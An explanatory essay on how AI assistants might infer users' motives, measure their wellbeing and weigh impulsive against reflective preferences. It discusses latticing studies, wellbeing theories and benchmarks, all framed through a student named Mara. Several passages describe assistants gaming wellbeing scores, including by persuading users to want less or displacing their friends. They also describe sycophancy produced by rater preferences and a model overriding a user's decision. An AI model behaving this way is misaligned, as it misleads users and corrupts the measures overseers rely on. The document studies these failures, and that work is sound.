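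Developers can still make progress by adding assumptions or other kinds of evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing quick behaviour, such as clicking on an article, with more deliberate behaviour, such as reading it to the end. They also suggest asking a small group what they really want and applying the answers to similar people. For example, a survey might find that 50-year-old pantry owners regret their Doritos and that 18-year-old athletes mostly don't. Applying these answers would improve the average pantry, but a 50-year-old who is happy with his Doritos would get fewer of them.

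An assistant can also keep several explanations for a person's behavior open. *MindZero* (2026) formalizes this by treating the person's beliefs and goals as hidden variables and estimating their probabilities from everything the person has done so far. A program judges how well a possible goal fits by working out what someone with that goal would have done and comparing it with what the person did. The exact calculation is often impractical because there are infinitely many possible goals.

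### Behaviour latticing

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, start from the inversion problem and try to solve it with language models. They define an *insight* as an inference about a person's underlying motivations. For computer use, their system builds three layers:

1. Observations. A program takes screenshots while the person works, and a language model describes what they did. Its instructions direct it to actions such as typing, pausing, deleting and switching between apps, because someone who reads a sad article isn't necessarily sad.
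2. Daily insights. A second model looks through the day's observations for recurring patterns and contradictions, groups them, and writes an explanation for each group.
3. Insights across days. The model repeats the process on the daily insights, to separate motives that keep appearing from those that belong to one situation. Each final insight comes with the contexts where it applies and the evidence underneath it.

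One of the paper's examples uses the ChatGPT conversations of a user called Amy, treating each conversation as a day. Amy asks for a more theoretical draft and then rejects the result as "too pretentious". The model infers from this and similar observations that she wants AI to speed up her writing, but that this conflicts with her strong personal voice. It then combines insights from several conversations to infer more broadly that she wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible. It limits this conclusion to her academic work.

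The links between layers are many-to-many, so one observation can support several insights and each insight can draw on many observations. Zhao and colleagues therefore call the structure a lattice. Suppose the system observes a user juggling administrative tasks. That observation, combined with one that she has volunteered for extra work in her lab, suggests that she takes on too much. It could also suggest "productive procrastination" when combined with a list of unfinished high-priority tasks. The system can keep both explanations, which is sensible when the evidence doesn't show which is right.

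The lattice can also connect activities that seem unrelated. One participant regularly checked Instagram likes, competitive programming rankings and other people's salaries. The lattice linked these habits and inferred that he judged himself largely by external measures. He knew he did all three but hadn't connected them. A system that groups observations by topic would probably have missed the connection.

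### Testing the insights

In the first test, nine people let the system record their screens for at least four days, then rated statements about themselves from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Half of the statements were insights from latticing, and half were propositions from the earlier General User Model (GUM). Across 174 ratings, the insights averaged 1.17 for depth, meaning that a statement revealed something important about who the person was. The GUM's propositions averaged −0.37.

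That large difference is not very surprising, because many of the GUM's propositions are plain facts. For example, one was that a participant used a particular timer website. Latticing produced the insight that the same person's productivity tools "signal an intent to work but do not always direct behavior".

The insights did slightly worse on accuracy, which is the harder test, averaging 1.30 against 1.72. Zhao and colleagues conclude that latticing adds depth without sacrificing accuracy, because the difference wasn't statistically significant in their main analysis (p = 0.08). It was significant in one of two alternative analyses (p = 0.04). The main result is compatible with no loss of accuracy, but also with a loss of about 0.9 points. People most likely found the insights a little less accurate, as one would expect when a system moves from describing behaviour to explaining it.

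The second test used an agent called DAWN, which uses the insights to choose what help to offer. Twelve other people recorded their screens. DAWN formed its insights from the first three days and proposed ways to help with tasks from the last day. A baseline agent proposed help with the same tasks using only relevant facts, such as the topic of a grant application. For a student writing a project report, the baseline offered an outline. DAWN had inferred that she switched to social media when her work felt uncertain, so it offered to divide the report into small tasks with scheduled breaks.

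The participants rated 140 proposals across 35 tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. DAWN averaged 4.60 for addressing their underlying needs, and the baseline averaged 3.84 (p = 0.01). Both averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness. Of DAWN's 70 proposals, 28 scored at least 6 for addressing needs, and 10 scored 2 or less. The baseline had about half as many proposals scoring at least 6.

This is decent evidence that knowing a person's motives can improve an assistant's suggestions, at least in that person's judgment. It probably overstates the benefit for ordinary requests, because a language model had selected tasks where personal knowledge seemed likely to make a big difference. The ratings were also for proposals, and nobody checked a month later whether the student had spent less time on social media or written a better report. When the agents tried to carry out a sample of the proposals, they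 completed 72%, and participants rated the quality slightly below neutral. Twenty of the 21 people in the two tests were students, so the results may not apply to people such as retirees or night-shift nurses.

### Can an insight feel true without being true?

In both tests, the people the system had described judged the results themselves. Nobody else knows as much about their lives, but they could still recognise themselves in a description that isn't right. A statement can seem accurate because it would fit almost anyone. Zhao and colleagues, for example, list as accurate the insight that a student pursued multiple commitments without a single clear focus, which plenty of undergraduates would say of themselves.

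Motives are harder to check than facts because people don't always know their own. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose between identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but when asked why, they talked about quality and nobody mentioned position. If a system had told a shopper that she chose a pair because it was on the right, she might well have marked a correct insight as wrong. People can also accept a wrong explanation of their motives, and a high rating doesn't show which mistake is more common.

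Some participants were very impressed. One said an insight "would take a therapist multiple meetings" to reach. This case has better support than most, because the participant had regularly discussed the same issue with their spouse before the study. Another compared reading the insights to looking in a mirror and finally understanding, which describes how the experience felt.

Zhao and colleagues compared their insights with GUM propositions about the same person, which doesn't separate true insights from flattering or familiar ones. Researchers could help separate them with a fairly cheap experiment, mixing each person's insights with a few written about a different participant and seeing whether people rated their own much higher. This test would be especially revealing among students with similar lives. Researchers could also ask a close friend to rate the insights, or use them to predict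 what the person will do next month.

izzyizzyi describes a related risk with written goals. When Claude discusses the blogger's life using files the blogger wrote, it can feel like a second opinion, although Claude may only be returning the same ideas "in a more authoritative tone". Agreement between the assistant and its user is weak evidence if the assistant got the idea from the user in the first place.

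### From a motive to a judgment about how to live

One error in the study shows how an assistant might go wrong. The system detected a tension between a participant's research and the time he spent cooking with friends, but it also treated that tension as harmful. This made him wonder whether he was cooking too much and whether his life was "in disarray". He agreed that cooking and research competed for his time, but he didn't think this was bad.

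The observations could support the opposite conclusion just as well. Research and cooking with friends compete for the same evenings, so either could be described as taking time from the other. To call one of them the problem, the system needs an assumption about which matters more, and screenshots can't provide it. They may even bias the answer, because a researcher's work produces screenshots all day, while an evening of cooking might leave only a few messages about who is bringing the wine. The system could easily infer from this data that research is the purpose of his life and that cooking interrupts it.

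The language model's instructions probably contribute too. They require at least three insights from each set of observations and recommend looking for tensions and contradictions, so a model that follows them will tend to find tensions even in a contented person's week. One participant called some of the insights "dramatized", and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the system overinterprets behaviour. They suggest adding estimates of uncertainty or letting the model decline to interpret, though they consider both technically difficult.

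They also give a reason to keep some judgment in the system. An assistant with no view about which direction is better will tend to reinforce whatever a person already does, like the pantry with its Doritos. They prefer to involve the user more, which seems right, but the user can't reject a judgment without seeing it. The man who cooked with friends read the insight about him in a study. If DAWN had instead used it to fill his free evenings with writing sessions, he might have thought the agent was just helping with his calendar.

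The other error arose because the system observed a woman only during her spring break. Several insights described "who [she] was at that moment" but didn't match how she saw herself. The layer that compares different days is supposed to prevent this, but every day it compared came from the same holiday. Recording for longer should help, but it would still be hard to know how long is enough, since a new baby or a bad job can shape someone's behaviour for a year or more without changing what they want from life.

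### Mara's two goal records

Mara has already written three goals. Suppose that her assistant also observes her laptop and phone for two weeks and uses something like latticing to infer her motives. It could end up with two quite different records:

| Subject | What Mara wrote | What the assistant inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Finish it | She puts off essays when she doubts she can write them well |
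| Sleep | Sleep more | She values the hours after ten because nobody needs anything from her |
| Money | Save money | She spends freely on meals with other people and little on herself |
| Family | Nothing | She uses a Thursday series to stay close to her sister |

In the written record, Thursday's takeaway and television looks like a small setback for all three goals, but in the inferred record it is part of how Mara keeps in touch with her sister, who watches the same episodes in another city and messages her throughout. Mara never listed this as a goal because it didn't occur to her that it was one, so an interview could easily have missed this valuable information.

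The other inferences are less reliable. Mara might stay up late because she enjoys the quiet or because she dreads the next day at work, and her screen activity would look much the same. She might put off essays because she doubts herself or because the deadlines are three weeks away. If the two weeks included her exams, the assistant could treat a stressful period as typical of her, the same mistake it made with the woman on spring break.

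The assistant could show Mara these inferences and ask whether they are right. Asking is better than acting on them silently, but she may approve "puts off essays when she doubts herself" because it sounds perceptive and she is in a hurry. If the assistant then saves it alongside the goals she wrote, neither she nor the assistant will later be able to tell that it began as a guess. Latticing already keeps links from each insight to the observations behind it. If the goal record also kept those links, along with the dates and a note of who first worded each entry, Mara could open the entry about her essays and see that it was based on four evenings in exam week.

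## How wellbeing is defined and measured

Even a perfect record of Mara's goals, which include a degree, more sleep and Thursdays with her sister, wouldn't show whether achieving them would make her life better, or how much of one is worth giving up for another. To judge that, her assistant needs a view of what makes a life better. Philosophers have three main kinds of theory about this, and each would lead the assistant to handle Thursday night differently.

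### Pleasure

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes Jeremy Bentham's version, in which the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity and how long it lasts. This suggests scoring each hour and adding up the scores. If Mara enjoys three hours of television at 2 points an hour and then spends eight tired hours on Friday at −1 point an hour, the evening leaves her 2 points worse off. A hedonist assistant would order the food and try to stop the series early. It would value her degree only for the enjoyment it brings and the misery it prevents.

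The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine would give people whatever experiences they most value, such as writing a great novel, and they would never find out that none of it was real. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, which suggests they care about more than how life feels. An assistant could do something similar on a small scale by telling Mara that a weak essay was excellent. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, so our dislike of the machine may be a useful habit of mind even if pleasure is all that matters. This reply isn't obviously wrong, but accepting it means distrusting a very firm intuition.

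### Desires, and what a wiser Mara would want

Desire theories avoid the experience machine objection, because someone who wants to write a novel wants to actually write it, not just to believe they have. They also explain why a person's wellbeing matters to that person, since getting what we want matters to us (Noggle, 1999, *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*). Economists had a more practical reason to adopt desire theories, since they could observe people's choices but not their feelings.

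The simplest desire theory of wellbeing counts only what a person wants now. An assistant that followed it would order a takeaway or queue a series whenever the person wanted one, without comment. But people can briefly want things that would harm them badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a boy who is so angry with his mother for forbidding him to go to a nightclub that he wants to kill himself to spite her.

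Adding up satisfied desires over a whole life handles the case of the angry boy but creates another problem. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy. If we simply count satisfied desires, each dose makes the addict's life better. An assistant that followed this theory could score well by creating small desires and then satisfying them.

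A more careful version gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole, so Mara's desire for a degree would usually outrank her desire for a fourth episode. But people may form these desires without knowing what the alternatives are like. A man who has trained as a monk since early childhood might choose to stay in the monastery only because he has no idea what life as a cook or gardener would be like.

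The obvious fix is to ask what people would want if they knew the facts. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) develops this idea into what philosophers call an ideal-adviser view. Railton imagines Lonnie, an ill traveller who craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie, with perfect powers of reasoning and imagination, would want him to want clear fluids instead. This adviser isn't dehydrated, so what matters is what he would want for Lonnie, not for himself. Railton calls this kind of good "objectified subjective interest", according to Metapsychology's review of his essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms*.

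A fully informed Mara would know how each way of spending Thursday would turn out, including whether the essay gets written and how much the evening means to her sister. She might want the actual Mara to have the takeaway, watch two episodes and go to bed. What the informed Mara would want seems like a good target for an assistant, but the assistant has to guess it from some messages, a calendar and a few weeks of screenshots. The actual Mara can't easily check the guess, because she isn't fully informed either.

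The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a deeper objection in the 1990s. To compare two lives properly, the adviser would have to know what each is like for the person living it, but living a life changes what someone notices and cares about. A Mara who spent ten years as an academic and a Mara who moved home to be near her sister might each find the other's life rather empty. It isn't clear that one person could hold both points of view and still form a single opinion. Even if the adviser could, she would be so unlike Mara that Mara could reasonably ask why this stranger's preferences should determine what is good for her. The objection is strongest for large choices such as careers, and weaker for small ones such as whether Lonnie should drink milk, which don't require comparing whole lives.

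### Lists of goods

Objective list theorists think that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. An assistant using such a list would count Mara's evening with her sister toward her wellbeing, even though she never wrote it down as a goal. It would also count what she learns in her degree, including in the modules that bore her.

Critics find objective-list theories elitist. One response is a hybrid theory, in which the goods on the list benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them. Another is to put autonomy on the list, so that Mara loses something when an assistant overrides her, even if the result is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what is good for someone from what others may do about it. Someone could believe that Mara would be much better off studying and still think that nobody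 has the right to make her study.

The assistant needn't combine the items on the list into a single score. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) object to models that place every part of a person's life on one scale, because this implies that any part can be traded for any other. They build on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which looks at what people are really able to do and be. They argue that people are entitled to a basic minimum in each area of life and can set their own priorities above it. On this approach, the assistant might treat a week of sleeping four hours a night as a problem that good television can't make up for. If Mara is getting seven hours, it would leave the trade-off between sleep and television to her.

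### Three ways to get a number

Software that learns from feedback needs a measurable signal. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recommend that studies of AI advice use two existing questionnaires, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, along with measures specific to the decision. Researchers also collect reports of people's mood at particular moments.

The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, has five statements. One is "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", which is roughly Miessler's loop in questionnaire form. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), giving a total between 5 and 35. In the original study, scores two months apart had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation drops considerably over several years, as expected of a measure that responds to changes in people's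 lives.

A correlation of 0.82 between scores taken two months apart is stable enough for comparing groups, but not for judging whether an assistant has helped one person. If scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 6 points, the change over two months has a standard deviation of 6 × √(2 × 0.18), or 3.6 points. About one person in 20 would therefore move by more than 7 points in either direction without any help from an assistant. If Mara's score rose from 22 to 25, that would be weak evidence that her assistant had helped.

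The PERMA Profiler is a 23-question survey based on the psychologist Martin Seligman's five components of wellbeing: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. People answer each question on a scale from 0 to 10. Each component has three questions, such as how often people become absorbed in what they are doing or achieve the important goals they have set. The other eight questions cover negative emotion, health, loneliness and overall happiness. People's scores are fairly stable when they retake the survey, but each component score depends on only three answers, so one odd answer can shift it noticeably.

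To collect momentary reports, a phone prompts the person several times a day to rate how they feel right then. A single rating is affected by hunger, company and the weather, so it reveals very little about how the person's life is going overall. An average over two weeks is much steadier, and it doesn't depend on how well the person remembers those weeks.

Different measures of wellbeing fit different theories of it. Mood reports fit hedonism. The PERMA Profiler resembles an objective-list theory, although it records what people think of their relationships rather than the relationships themselves. The Satisfaction with Life Scale is closest to a desire theory because it lets people judge their lives by their own standards. Researchers who choose a questionnaire are therefore partly choosing a theory, often without noticing.

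### How to raise the score without improving the life

An assistant that learned from momentary mood could prompt Mara when the food arrived and leave her alone on Friday morning. It might not need to time its prompts this way, because people who feel awful may ignore them anyway. It could also learn to steer her away from unpleasant things that would benefit her later, such as a difficult conversation with her sister or the first hour of an essay.

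Life satisfaction scores can also rise when an assistant persuades someone to want less, for instance by convincing Mara that degrees are overrated. That would sometimes be good for her, just as a good friend may help someone let go of impossible standards. But the score rises by the same amount whether or not wanting less is good for her, so training an assistant on it would reward the persuasion either way.

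An assistant could increase how often Mara reports achieving her important goals on the PERMA Profiler by helping her set easier ones. It could also become the main source of the support she reports, while her friends hear from her less, because the question about support from others doesn't specify that the others must be human.

A wellbeing score can also miss a lasting improvement. Anderson and colleagues cite evidence that people get used to changes, so a short-term rise in happiness may not last. If Mara starts sleeping properly and takes it for granted after six months, her score could return to its starting point even though her life is better. A system trained on the score alone would infer that sleep had done little for her.

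### Why models learn from something else

Wellbeing scores play little part in how companies train today's chat models. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters choose which of two replies they prefer and training makes replies like the chosen one more likely. Anderson and colleagues think this works well when people can judge success immediately, as with a clear explanation or working code. It works badly for advice about life, where the reply someone wants to hear may not be the one that helps. Training on those choices favours agreement and reassurance, and so encourages *sycophancy*, meaning agreement or praise that the facts don't justify.

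Commercial incentives also favor measuring usage over wellbeing. A company can see within days whether people use its assistant more, but it rarely finds out whether they regretted its advice. Usage-based pricing and retention targets reward companies for more conversation, even when the person would be better off with less.

If Mara receives 20 replies a day and answers one questionnaire a month, the company could collect 600 ratings of individual replies each month but only one report of how she is doing. If she reports doing badly, the company has to work out which of the 600 replies contributed, if any, when she was also sitting exams and arguing with her landlord. Researchers call this a credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues argue that training tends to follow the more plentiful signal, so the model gets better at pleasing people but isn't trained on how their lives turn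 out.

In the paper's example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals, and the assistant replies, "They're probably just busy...don't overthink it." Saying this once is fine, and a rater would probably like it. Repeated over several weeks, though, it can delay an honest look at the relationship, and ratings of single replies would not capture that harm.

They propose three kinds of training signal that look further ahead, at very different costs:

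1. Score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing. Does it help the person live with uncertainty, consider the other person's point of view, and feel supported without hearing that they are right? This is the cheapest option because it needs no waiting. But researchers would first have to show that such replies lead to better outcomes, or the model will just learn a new style.
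2. Train a second model to forecast how a conversation will turn out from the part that has happened so far. The assistant then gets feedback after every reply. This costs more, since the forecaster needs examples with known outcomes, and someone still has to decide which outcome counts as good.
3. Compare whole conversations, and prefer those that end in less regret or greater clarity to those that end in "I wish I'd seen it sooner". This avoids having to assign credit to individual replies, but it is the most expensive option because researchers must follow people up over time.

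Developers can build the second signal with *potential-based shaping*, in which the reward for each reply is the change in the forecast. Suppose the forecast chance of a good outcome goes from 0.5 to 0.4 and then to 0.7. The two replies receive rewards of −0.1 and +0.3, which add up to 0.2, the difference between the last forecast and the first. Any other route from 0.5 to 0.7 would give the same total, so the model gains nothing by upsetting someone and then cheering them up. The method spreads a late reward over earlier replies without changing which behaviour is best overall. However, if developers chose the outcome badly, the model will learn the wrong behaviour faster.

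Regret is hard to use as an outcome measure because it depends partly on luck. If the assistant reassures a user that her silent admirer is just busy, and he is, she won't regret the reassurance, however careless it was. If he was losing interest, she may regret even good advice. Comparing whole conversations would therefore require many users in similar situations, and preferably some random variation in what the assistant told them. Measuring regret also raises privacy concerns, because the company has to ask users how things turned out. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, and want follow-ups to be voluntary and minimal. They would start with an opt-in mode, so that people who only want something simple, such as a recipe, aren't included in the experiment.

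They also avoid committing to one theory of wellbeing. That is reasonable in an argument for better measurement, but a company training a model has to choose one. Regret is a person's own judgment of a choice, progress depends on which goals the person has, and most objective-list theories count health as good whatever the person thinks of it. If Mara drops her degree and is glad she did, a measure of regret would rate the outcome as good, while a measure of progress toward the degree would rate it as bad.

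### Training models for flourishing

In May 2026, researchers at universities and at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic made a broader proposal. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Positive Alignment* that most AI safety work aims to prevent harm. They compare this with a period when psychologists mainly studied mental illness and learned more about suffering than about what makes a life good. A model can obey every safety rule and still flatter people or do their thinking for them. The researchers want developers to keep the safety rules but also train models to support human flourishing, a broad term for a life that goes well in many respects.

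The proposal covers every stage of training. Developers would include more examples of people reasoning well about relationships and moral problems, train on conversations that run over long periods, and reward models for handling conflicts between values such as honesty and comfort. The assistant's memory would separate a person's long-term projects from their impulses. For quicker feedback, Laukkonen and colleagues suggest tracking whether people feel more autonomous, competent and connected to others, and whether they can later do a task alone. An assistant that helped Mara plan her essay would score well on that last measure if she needed less help with her next essay.

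They don't choose between theories of wellbeing. In their view, virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness, so an assistant should support all of these together. This is appealing when the goods are compatible, but Mara's assistant needs guidance mainly when they conflict. On Thursday night, pleasure and her sister compete with sleep and coursework.

Someone also has to decide what counts as flourishing. Laukkonen and colleagues ask whether this should be individuals, communities, companies, democratic institutions or some combination, and they admit that there is no neutral standpoint. They propose that users have the final say over their own aims, that communities be able to adapt models to their own values, and that many institutions share oversight. They contrast this division of control with China, where the law requires generative AI to reflect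 the Communist Party's "core socialist values".

In one experiment in shared decision-making, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests. This is encouraging for rules that should apply to everyone, but it helps less with Mara's decision about whether to finish her degree, because people can agree that a model should be honest without having a useful opinion about what she should do.

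Letting each user define wellbeing is a good principle, but most people will never write a definition, and few will open a settings page to choose between hedonism and an objective list. For most users, the assistant will use a default definition that a company chose.

### Scoring models on wellbeing

Several benchmarks try to score how well models support their users. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on 1,229 questions covering character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have correct answers, and other language models grade the open-ended replies. The best model scored 72 out of 100 in July 2025, so the scores are now old.

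The total score is a geometric mean of seven areas, so a weakness in one area lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. A model with 80 in six areas and 20 in the seventh would average 71, but its geometric mean would be 66. Six of the areas come from work by the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who regarded religious community as a route to flourishing, not one of its main components. The technology company Gloo, which led the project, added faith as the seventh, drawing on research by Barna, a group that studies faith and culture. Including faith is clearly right for many religious people, but for an atheist it makes the ranking depend partly on something they don't want from an assistant.

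HumaneBench, a benchmark from November 2025, tests whether models protect wellbeing under pressure. According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, researchers gave 15 models 800 prompts on subjects such as body image and unhealthy attachment. Many models did better when told to put people's wellbeing first, but most became harmful when told to disregard it. How well they protected wellbeing apparently depended a good deal on their deployers' instructions.

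*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the largest effort so far and combines material from 26 benchmarks, including the two above. A language model plays a teenager or an adult who talks to the model under test for up to six turns, often pressing it to misbehave. Another model then judges whether a particular good or bad behaviour occurred. Across 48,540 conversations, the ten models tested showed the good behaviour 68.7% of the time and avoided the bad behaviour 53.1% of the time.

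The models did worst at supporting learning, where they avoided the bad behaviour in only 16.3% of conversations. They typically failed by doing the work for the student. They also did poorly at leaving decisions to the user. In one conversation, a simulated user was weighing a dull but stable job against a better one far from family and friends. GPT-5.6 Terra first listed considerations, but when the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." The benchmark counts this as a failure, which fits objective list theories that include autonomy as part of wellbeing. Terra had certainly overstated its confidence, as it conceded when challenged. But on a simple desire theory, a firm recommendation would benefit the user, who had asked for an answer several times.

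A panel of 19 outside experts reviewed a sample of the results. When several experts rated the same conversation, the automated judge matched the majority 83.3% of the time. The experts considered the tests' example conversations adequate in only 20 of 33 assessments. The simulated users were designed to be unusually pushy, so the failure rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

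Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that they measure models' behavior, not its effects on people. A model that invites users to think for themselves passes the test even if no one becomes more independent. The six-turn conversations are also too short to reveal growing dependence or the loss of a skill. Each conversation starts with no history, so a model that reassures Mara once looks the same as an assistant that has reassured her every Thursday since September.

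## Comparing behaviour with goals, and deciding which preferences count

At eleven at night, Mara asks her assistant to play a fourth episode. Her goal record contains "sleep more", so the assistant must decide whether to follow the request or the goal. Economists have studied conflicts like this for decades, mostly through choices about snacks and pensions. Computer scientists have since worked on a harder version, in which a person's preferences change over time and the assistant may be causing the change.

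### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a simple model of someone going through a stream of items, such as posts, videos or episodes. The model divides the person into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the latest item, and a reflective self, which plans ahead.

The model uses four numbers:

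- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, the person goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self would still gain from another.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still gaining.
- W is the value of whatever the person would otherwise do with the time, such as sleep.

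A session has two phases. While the reflective self is still gaining, the person gets through 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each leaves them better off by v − W. After that, they would like to stop but can't until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs them W. The expected benefit of a session is therefore:

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

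The reflective self chooses to start only if this total is above zero. So someone may avoid an app full of good material because they know they won't be able to close it.

Suppose that an episode is worth 3 to Mara's reflective self and the same time asleep is worth 1. At first p is 0 and q is 0.5, so she watches two episodes on average. Then the streaming service makes a change, and her average doubles. The table shows two changes that would have this effect:

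| Setting | p | q | Average episodes | Benefit to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| A series that stays interesting for longer | 0 | 0.75 | 4 | 8 |
| More cliffhangers | 0.67 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |

A company that records only viewing time can't tell these changes apart, although one doubles the benefit to Mara and the other halves it. If the company kept adding cliffhangers until p reached 0.8, she would watch six episodes on average and gain nothing. If p rose any higher, she would stop using the service. The company would see her viewing rise steadily and then drop to zero.

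Cliffhangers can also make a series more enjoyable, so moreish content isn't always bad. Suppose that v rises with p, from 3 when p is 0 towards 5 as p approaches 1. Mara then benefits most when p is 0.5, where she watches three episodes on average. A company that maximised her viewing would raise p to about 0.88, where she would watch nine or ten episodes and again gain nothing.

Companies can get some idea of which situation they are in by asking people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. With the longer-lasting series, each extra episode adds 2 to Mara's benefit. With the cliffhangers in the table, her benefit peaks at three or four episodes, and after eleven or more she is worse off than if she had never started. Satisfaction that rises and then falls therefore suggests that people value the content but find it hard to leave.

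A personal assistant can also interrupt. In the model, a break is an item with little value and little appeal to the impulsive self, so it gives the reflective self a chance to decide. If Mara usually stops when her assistant asks whether she wants another episode, impulse was probably keeping her watching, whereas if she usually continues, she was probably still enjoying herself. But she may also stop out of embarrassment, because the assistant knows about her sleep goal.

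A longer list of suggestions is also more likely to contain a temptation. If each suggestion has a 20% chance of tempting the impulsive self, the chance that at least one does is 36% for a list of two and 89% for a list of ten. But a longer list also gives the reflective self more to choose from, so a shorter list isn't always better. In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, offering more options led the person to gain more and watch less, because the risk of getting drawn in made them choosier.

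The model leaves out some things that matter for a real assistant. It assumes people accurately predict how much they will gain from a session, but someone who underestimates p will keep starting sessions and regretting them. It also assumes watching doesn't change what a person likes.

### Is the reflective self the real one?

All these calculations count only what the reflective self gains. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. But the fourth episode might be the best part of Mara's week, and her plan to sleep more might come from a vague feeling that responsible people go to bed early.

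*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen that should reduce confidence in plans. Workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later, a decision one might expect to be reflective. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. So a plan can depend on a passing state, much as an impulse can. If Mara wrote "sleep more" after a terrible night, she may have been giving sleep more weight than she usually would.

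Many behavioural economists handle inconsistent choices by treating some of them as mistakes. They try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This approach is called *preference purification*. Infante and colleagues argue that it assumes an *inner rational agent*, a hidden decision-maker with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices. In their view, Thaler and Sunstein rely on something like this agent when they promise to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

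Infante and colleagues test the idea in Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria, where a customer, Joe, takes either cake or fruit, depending on which is displayed more prominently. To find out what Joe really wants, they imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. But he may have no formula for weighing health against enjoyment, so this knowledge might not settle the choice. He still feels Joe's inclination to take the more prominent food, and following it wouldn't break any rule of reasoning. In that case, correcting all of Joe's mistakes would reveal no hidden preference for the cafeteria director to satisfy.

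A defender of purification could insist that a truly rational person must be able to rank any two options. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily, and it would be hard to argue that Joe had held that ranking all along.

Identifying the inner agent with slow, deliberate thinking, which psychologists call System 2, doesn't help much either. Infante and colleagues point out that fast, automatic thinking evolved first, and that deliberate thinking seems to support it when automatic thinking runs into difficulty. There is no obvious reason, then, to expect deliberate thinking to produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

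This is a good argument against the idea that everyone has a correct answer hidden inside them, but it doesn't make all choices equally good evidence of what people want. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are fairly uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. It is similarly uncontroversial for a dot to find its owner a cheaper internet deal. Mara wrote down her sleep goal herself, so an assistant that mentions it is comparing two things she has asked for. The critique becomes a serious problem when the assistant goes beyond uncontroversial mistakes and stated goals, and claims to know what she would want if she were thinking clearly.

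The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the critique's targets, published a comment on it. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they had attacked. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality (how someone reasons) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together). On the structural account, an economist can look for a consistent version of a person's preferences without claiming that an inner agent already holds it. This makes purification more plausible as psychology, but Mara could make her preferences consistent by going to bed or by deleting her sleep goal, and consistency alone doesn't favour either.

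### Using only the choices that agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed a method based on where a person's choices agree, which doesn't need hidden preferences. They say that a person *unambiguously* chooses x over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the time of the choice, the order of the options or the default.

Suppose Mara always picks the cheaper of two identical takeaways, whether she is planning on Sunday or hungry on Thursday. Her assistant can safely treat the cheaper one as better for her. But when she plans on Sunday, she chooses an early night over a fourth episode, and then on Thursday she chooses the episode. She doesn't unambiguously choose one over the other, so Bernheim and Rangel's method can't rank them.

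The method can't rank options in a circle, with bed above television, television above reading, and reading above bed. It also never ranks an available alternative above the option someone chose, as long as that choice counts as evidence. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other ranking with this second property orders fewer pairs of options.

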